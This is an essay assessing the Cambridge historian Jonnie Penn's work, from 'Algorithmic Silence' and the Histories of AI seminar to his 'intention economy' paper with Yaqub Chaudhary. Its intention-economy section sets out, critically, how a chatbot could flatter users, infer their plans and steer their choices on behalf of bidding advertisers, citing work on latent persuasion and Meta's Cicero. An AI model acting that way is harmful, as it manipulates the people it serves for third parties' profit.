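- Intellectual debt, Zittrain's term, is the explaining that people put off when a system gives useful answers and nobody knows why.
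- Critique is the work of finding and fixing the harm that systems do, much of it at public expense.
- Participatory labour is what users do for nothing, from scanning their own shopping to proving that they aren't robots.

Such work can grow quickly. By Penn's figures, Facebook had 12 content moderators in 2009, or one for every ten million users. By 2019, even though software had improved, it had at least 15,000, or one for every 150,000 users.

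Penn uses historical cases to make the same point about earlier machines. Computing pioneers had not expected bugs, and Maurice Wilkes, who developed the EDSAC computer in the 1940s, recalled realising that he would spend much of his remaining life correcting his own programs. Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that household appliances made more work for the American women who used them, partly by changing who did which chores. Penn also cites Karl Marx, who accused Charles Babbage of treating cogs like people while overlooking the humanity of his craftsmen.

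He cites facial recognition bans in American cities and the right to disconnect, which limits work contact outside working hours, as examples of algorithmic silence. He wants to connect such measures into a wider movement. They are less alike than he suggests, since a ban removes a tool, while the right to disconnect only restricts when a boss can expect an answer to an email.

Penn cites the cardiologist Eric Topol, who reports that burnout among doctors fell from 53 to 13 per cent when a clinic took the computer out of the exam room and gave them medical assistants. Because the clinic made both changes, the figure can't show how much of the drop came from removing the computer.

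Penn's main demand is to reverse the burden of proof. Enthusiasts would have to show in advance why a community should accept a system, and that it works without unpaid or badly paid people cleaning up after it. They and their backers would also pay for the experiment. This would favour whatever is already in place, and Penn does not similarly count the clerks, queues and lost files in non-digital systems. He admits that algorithmic silence "could also be abused" but doesn't explain how. An agency could, for example, avoid scrutiny by refusing to keep searchable records.

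The argument also applies to WeClock, which gives workers one more thing to manage on their phones. Penn could reply that a three-week study is a temporary burden, and that its purpose is to win back time.

### The spread of AI since 2021

Since Penn wrote the article, computing has continued to spread and AI use has grown sharply, so a call to decomputerise can easily look futile. AI systems have also become far more capable, which is a bigger problem for his argument. In 2021 he treated the "AI Revolution" as largely a sales story that protected the status quo, and expected no significant change to the social order, a view that looks much less convincing in 2026.

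Penn predicted that decision systems would become cheaper and more common, so their wider use does not by itself refute him. He also wrote that the work of looking after them would increase, "perhaps precipitously". According to his Harvard page, he argues in his TIME essay "The Next Tech Backlash Will Be About Hygiene" (18 March 2024) that bringing more AI into our lives may harm our basic hygiene.

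The same page describes decomputerisation as a historical phenomenon that tracks "the jagged limits of AI adoption". On that view, some places can give up a technology, as cities did with facial recognition, while its total use rises. This is a reasonable reply, but it is much more modest than Penn's hope for a "deindustrial revolution" at the end of the 2021 article.

It is harder to say whether AI can do the upkeep too. Penn argues that each new system needs integrating in turn, so the work never ends. But the total amount of work could still be small. If each new system needs a tenth of the upkeep it takes over, an hour of work becomes six minutes, then 36 seconds. Penn is right only if upkeep grows faster than the savings, or falls on people who get none of them.

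He has reasons to expect this. Google researchers warned that in machine learning "Changing Anything Changes Everything", so one repair can make several others necessary. And when tools are cheap, organisations are tempted to install more than they can track. But whether the burden outweighs the savings has to be measured case by case, and Penn's proposal to audit all the labour behind a system would be a good way to do it.

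His argument about democracy would hold even if AI needed no upkeep. People who can't follow how a system decides who gets benefits have lost some control over their government, however cheap and accurate the system is, and the problem grows as officials use more AI. This supports leaving some decisions to humans where people need to be able to contest them, as in policing or welfare, but it gives much less reason to avoid using AI to forecast a warehouse's stock.

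## Research and teaching at Cambridge since the doctorate

After finishing his doctorate in 2020, Penn worked on "Histories of Artificial Intelligence: A Genealogy of Power", a seminar hosted by Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science. Like his thesis, it was about where AI came from, but it covered many more people and places. The Mellon Foundation, an American funder of the humanities, paid for it as one of its Sawyer Seminars.

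Penn organised the seminar with five other academics: Syed Mustafa Ali, Stephanie Dick, Sarah Dillon, Matthew Jones and Richard Staley. The University of Cambridge describes him on the seminar's site as "a co-organiser and postdoc", which is more accurate than the Berkman Klein Center's statement that he "led" it.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Histories of Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers ran a reading group, training in historical methods, a research seminar and a summer school. They also gave awards to researchers, three of whom (Olessia Kirtchik, Bruno Moreschi and Sananda Sahoo) later wrote for the seminar's journal issue. They produced a model syllabus and a bibliography for people who wanted to teach the subject.

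The group met at Homerton College on 14 and 15 December 2021 to work on the journal issue. Authors shared their drafts in advance and discussed them in four panels, according to the University of Cambridge's *Winter Symposium*. Penn presented an early version of "Animo nullius", his comparison of AI with the colonial seizure of land. He also chaired two sessions, including one with papers on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's eight months in Calcutta and on khipus, the knotted strings on which Andean peoples kept records.

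### The Management Age

The issue appeared in 2023 in *BJHS Themes*, a journal of the British Society for the History of Science, with 14 articles and an introduction by the six organisers. In *Histories of artificial intelligence*, Ali, Dick and colleagues argue that AI belongs to a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s, and that people misunderstand it when they treat it as a product of the Information Age, which began in the 1950s. On this view, states, empires and companies have long counted, sorted and directed people, and AI lets them do more of it.

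The issue has four themes. Hidden labour, which Penn also wrote about in "Algorithmic Silence", is the human work behind automatic systems. Encoded behaviour is how these systems shape their users' conduct. Disingenuous rhetoric refers to the gap between what promoters promise and what the systems do, and cognitive injustice to definitions of intelligence that leave out some people's knowledge.

The thesis is most convincing where a government is the customer. In the mid-2010s the Argentine province of Salta worked with Microsoft on a system to predict teenage pregnancies. Alexa Hagerty, Florencia Aranda and Jemio connect the system to worries about underpopulation that date from the nineteenth century. Sahoo traces a similar history in India, from statistical research in the 1920s to Aadhaar, the world's largest biometric identity system, which the government launched in 2010.

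Harry Law's article on Bell Labs supports Penn more directly. Researchers there built networks that could read handwritten numerals, and they called a way of managing a network's statistical weights "optimal brain damage". The name, which had little to do with the technique, is a good later example of the borrowed vocabulary that Penn found in the 1950s.

But the thesis is so broad that it is hard to see what would count against it. The editors note that the verb "manage" entered English in the mid-sixteenth century, but people ran estates and armies long before that. They also write that they had not expected so many contributors to stress management. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the contributors were writing for a seminar with "power" in its title.

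Some of the articles also point to aims other than power. Aaron Mendon-Plasek writes about researchers in the early 1950s who hoped that machines would surprise people with new interpretations of data. Flora Lysen shows that radiologists became interested in computers after studies in the 1950s exposed how often they misread X-rays. A hospital that wants to miss fewer cases of lung disease is engaged in a kind of management, but it would be odd to describe this mainly as an exercise of power.

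None of the collection's 14 published articles is about China, although Bo An presented a paper on early AI in China at the symposium. This is a large gap for a history that aims to look beyond the West.

### Posts and titles

Penn's titles have changed several times since the seminar, and many of the old ones are still online.

| Where | Earlier titles | Title in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LCFI | Associate Fellow, Research Fellow | Assistant Research Professor (Senior Fellow, according to Harvard) |
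| AI Ethics and Society master's | Course Co-Leader, Assistant Teaching Professor | Associate Teaching Professor and co-director |
| St Edmund's College | Research Fellow | Bye-Fellow |

He was already an Associate Fellow of LCFI when the seminar's site listed him as its postdoc. By May 2024 he was a Research Fellow there, the title he used in Chaudhary and Penn (2024), *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*. According to Harvard's page, he is also Project Development Lead of LCFI's "Histories of AI" initiative, a network of several hundred scholars. The page gives no starting date, but the initiative shares the seminar's name and probably grew out of it.

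The staff list of the Institute for Technology and Humanity gives Penn's current Cambridge titles. The institute opened in November 2023, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*, so the list is newer than most of the biographies that contradict it.

### The master's in AI Ethics and Society

The Master of Studies in AI Ethics and Society is a part-time degree for people with jobs. LCFI teaches it with the university's continuing education department. It began between late 2019 and 2022. Stephen Cave, LCFI's executive director, introduced the new degree in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence*, which opens with a speech from September 2019. By 2022 the degree had won the "Best Course in AI" award from CogX, a London technology festival, according to the University of Cambridge. Penn, Dillon and Staley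 had spoken at the festival the year before.

Many applicants work for technology companies, and others come from government, finance, education or health. Cambridge plans for about 65 students in each intake and receives around four applications for every place, according to the university's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*. Applicants normally need a good first degree, but relevant professional experience can take its place.

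Students spend four separate weeks in Cambridge. For the next intake, the first is in September 2027 and the last in September 2028. Between these visits they watch recorded lectures and join live online discussions, usually on Fridays. The first year covers the nature and history of AI, its ethical and social problems, and how to govern it. The opening module includes the history of "computing and administration", the pairing at the centre of Penn's thesis. In the second year, students learn research methods from several disciplines and write a 15,000-word dissertation, which counts for half the final grade.

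The job is slightly at odds with Penn's 2021 warning that critics of technology could make citizens dependent on yet another group of experts, since one of the degree's stated aims is to "develop experts". Penn could answer that a civil servant who takes the course can question a system before her department buys it, which is closer to what he wanted than hiring an outside auditor afterwards. The course also covers activism. Still, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence advertises "tools for Responsible AI leadership" in its *Master of Studies*, and graduates who make a living advising on AI will have a reason to keep it in use.

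### The intention economy

Penn's best-known work since his doctorate is "Beware the Intention Economy", which he wrote with Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at LCFI. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published it on 30 December 2024, so some pages date it to 2025.

In the attention economy, companies sell access to people's limited attention. An advertiser buys a moment on someone's screen now, or space on a billboard next month. Chaudhary and Penn think large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, could support a second market, in signals of what people plan or want to do. They call this the intention economy. According to the University of Cambridge, they describe it as the attention economy "plotted in time". Companies would track how a person's attention and way of talking lead to later choices, and sell access to those choices while they were still forming.

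Put in order, the process they describe would go roughly like this:

1. A person talks to an assistant about work, money or the weekend. The assistant is friendly and flattering, so the person tells it more than she would type into a search box.
2. The system works out her age, politics, mood and plans, both from what she says and from how she says it.
3. It combines this with her past behaviour and separates passing whims from intentions that last. Chaudhary expects the lasting ones to be "extremely profitable for advertisers".
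4. Companies bid for the chance to reach her, either immediately or at a later moment when she is likely to be receptive.
5. The assistant delivers the winner's message in words that suit her, and her reply gives the system more to work with.

In their own example, which the Conversable Economist blog reprints, an assistant asks whether the user has thought about seeing a Spider-Man film tonight. In a second version, it remarks that she had mentioned feeling overworked and offers to book the cinema ticket it had discussed with her.

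An example with invented numbers shows why a cinema might pay for the second version. Suppose the cinema makes £5 on each extra ticket. If an ordinary online advert persuades one viewer in a thousand to go, each viewing is worth half a penny. If the assistant's well-timed offer has a one in ten chance of persuading this user, it is worth 50p. If warmer wording raises the chance to one in five, the offer is worth £1, so the company that runs the auction has a reason to influence her decision as well as predict it.

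However, if she had already decided to go, the cinema gains nothing from the prompt unless it keeps her away from a rival. The most valuable customer is someone who has not quite decided, which is why the two researchers worry about companies reaching people before they have made up their minds.

### How new it is, and how real

The blogger at the Conversable Economist was "only partially persuaded" that any of this is fundamentally new, and pointed out that Vance Packard had described how businesses manipulate desires in *The Hidden Persuaders* in 1957. Search engines already sell intentions, since anyone who types "cinema tickets tonight" has stated one.

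Chaudhary and Penn reply that LLMs can influence people's higher-order intentions, "what they want to want", a phrase they take from the writer James Williams. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. A tobacco advert works on the first desire, while an assistant that talks to him every day could wear down the second, and he might never notice. The difference is real, but it would be one of cost and scale, since human salespeople and bad friends have always been able to do the same.

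The two researchers closely read technical papers, critical literature and remarks by technology executives. This can show that the parts exist and that companies are interested in them, but not whether anyone has put the parts together, how much money is involved or whether the persuasion would work. The researchers accept the first limit, writing that the intention economy is for now "more aspiration than reality".

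The corporate remarks are the weakest part of the evidence, because "intent" has several meanings. OpenAI asked in 2023 for data "that expresses human intention", but a company can want such data to train a model that follows instructions. In Apple's App Intents, a set of tools that developers use to connect apps to the Siri assistant, an "intent" is an action that an app can perform. Apple does encourage developers to predict what users will do next, which is closer to the paper's meaning, but a phone can suggest an alarm at bedtime without selling anything. A better fit is the remark by a director at Shopify, which makes software for online shops, who spoke of chatbots coming in "to explicitly get the user's intent".

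The research they cite is more convincing. In their companion paper of May 2024, Chaudhary and Penn describe work by Robin Staab and colleagues, who found that LLMs can infer personal details from harmless-looking chat and can steer a conversation to draw out more. They also use an experiment on what Maurice Jakesch and colleagues call "latent persuasion". Jakesch's team had a writing assistant that favoured particular opinions offer to continue people's sentences whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second, and examined whether the suggestions influenced the writers' own opinions. Chaudhary and Penn suggest that a company could make such a system "active", which Jakesch's team did not do, by training it to keep adjusting its suggestions until the writer's views began to change.

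Chaudhary and Penn's main proof of concept is Cicero, a program that Meta announced in 2022. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players win by making and breaking alliances. An ordinary chatbot produces a likely reply to the text it has just read, whereas Cicero first chooses a plan and then writes messages to advance it. Cicero shows that a program can talk strategically, but Diplomacy players know that everyone may be lying, and the game has a clear winner for a program to train on. People who ask an assistant for help are less guarded, which could make them easier to persuade, but their lives have no such clear outcome to train on. Chaudhary and Penn also speculate that the name Cicero, after the Roman orator, hints at Meta's plans to sell persuasion as a service, though a name is weak evidence for this.

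Advertising in chatbots would not by itself prove them right. As early as February 2023, Microsoft announced that adding LLMs to its Bing search engine would create "new value for advertisers". A chatbot that shows a labelled hotel advert because someone has just asked about hotels is doing what search engines already did. It would come much closer to the intention economy if it stored the person's travel plans and let companies bid on them weeks later, or if a hotel's payment changed the wording of the answer. A regulator could check for both by inspecting the auctions and the contracts.

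Penn says that public awareness is "the key" to avoiding the wrong path, though he also warns of what will happen "unless regulated". Awareness would not help much if people can't tell which of an assistant's friendly suggestions are paid for. In 2021 he proposed that enthusiasts should have to justify a system before a community accepts it, and that rule would be more useful to a regulator.

### Reception, and an earlier intention economy

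The idea spread quickly outside universities. Naughton (2026), in his Observer column *Big tech profited from our attention*, called the paper the most interesting answer he had seen to the question of what might replace the attention economy. He suggested that doubtful readers ask ChatGPT to write a short profile of them based on their past conversations. Mishra (2025), in *The Hammer Shapes the Mind*, connected the paper with "artificial intimacy", in which AI systems simulate care to exploit people's social instincts. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* describes a hypothetical "curiosity graph" that would record how a person's questions change over time and could be traded. These writers extend the warning more than they test it, and the Conversable Economist's short objection is still one of the more useful responses.

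Doc Searls, an American writer on technology, had coined the term "intention economy" years earlier for almost the opposite arrangement, and in 2012 he published a book called *The Intention Economy*. In his version, customers announce what they want and sellers compete to provide it, so nobody needs to spy on customers. The cinema-goer's own software would request one ticket for Friday evening for under £12, and cinemas would reply with offers.

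Searls restated this meaning in April in ProjectVRM's *The Original and the Eventual Intention Economy* (2026), without mentioning Chaudhary and Penn. He thinks AI agents could make his version practical, but only if individuals own and run them. He writes that today's assistants are at best "friendly suction cups on the tentacles of giants". In January, he had admitted in Imagining the Digital Future's *AI Is the World's Largest Magic 8 Ball* (2026) that the economy he described "still hasn't happened".

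The two versions need much of the same technology and differ mainly in whom the assistant works for, a point on which Searls and Penn largely agree. Searls's solution has a weakness, since a cinema that knows her limit is £12 has little reason to offer a ticket for £8. Even with a well-behaved agent, one person may be unable to bargain well. The data co-operatives that Penn wrote about in 2019 would suit this problem better, because they could negotiate for thousands of members at once, but he and Chaudhary are better known for the warning than for any such remedy.

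### Work in progress

Penn is now developing the intention economy research into a book, according to the Berkman Klein Center. A book would give him room to examine how much of this market companies have actually built, a question the paper left open.

He has also begun a project with LCFI and Hughes Hall, another Cambridge college, to measure the long-term economic and social effects of climate instability on AI's supply chains, which run from mines through chip factories to data centres. A drought, for example, could slow a chip factory that needs large amounts of very pure water, and so delay companies that had planned on having the chips. Researchers more often study how much AI's use of energy and water harms the climate. The project builds on Penn's point from 2021 that all physical systems break down, and he will need figures as well as archives for it.
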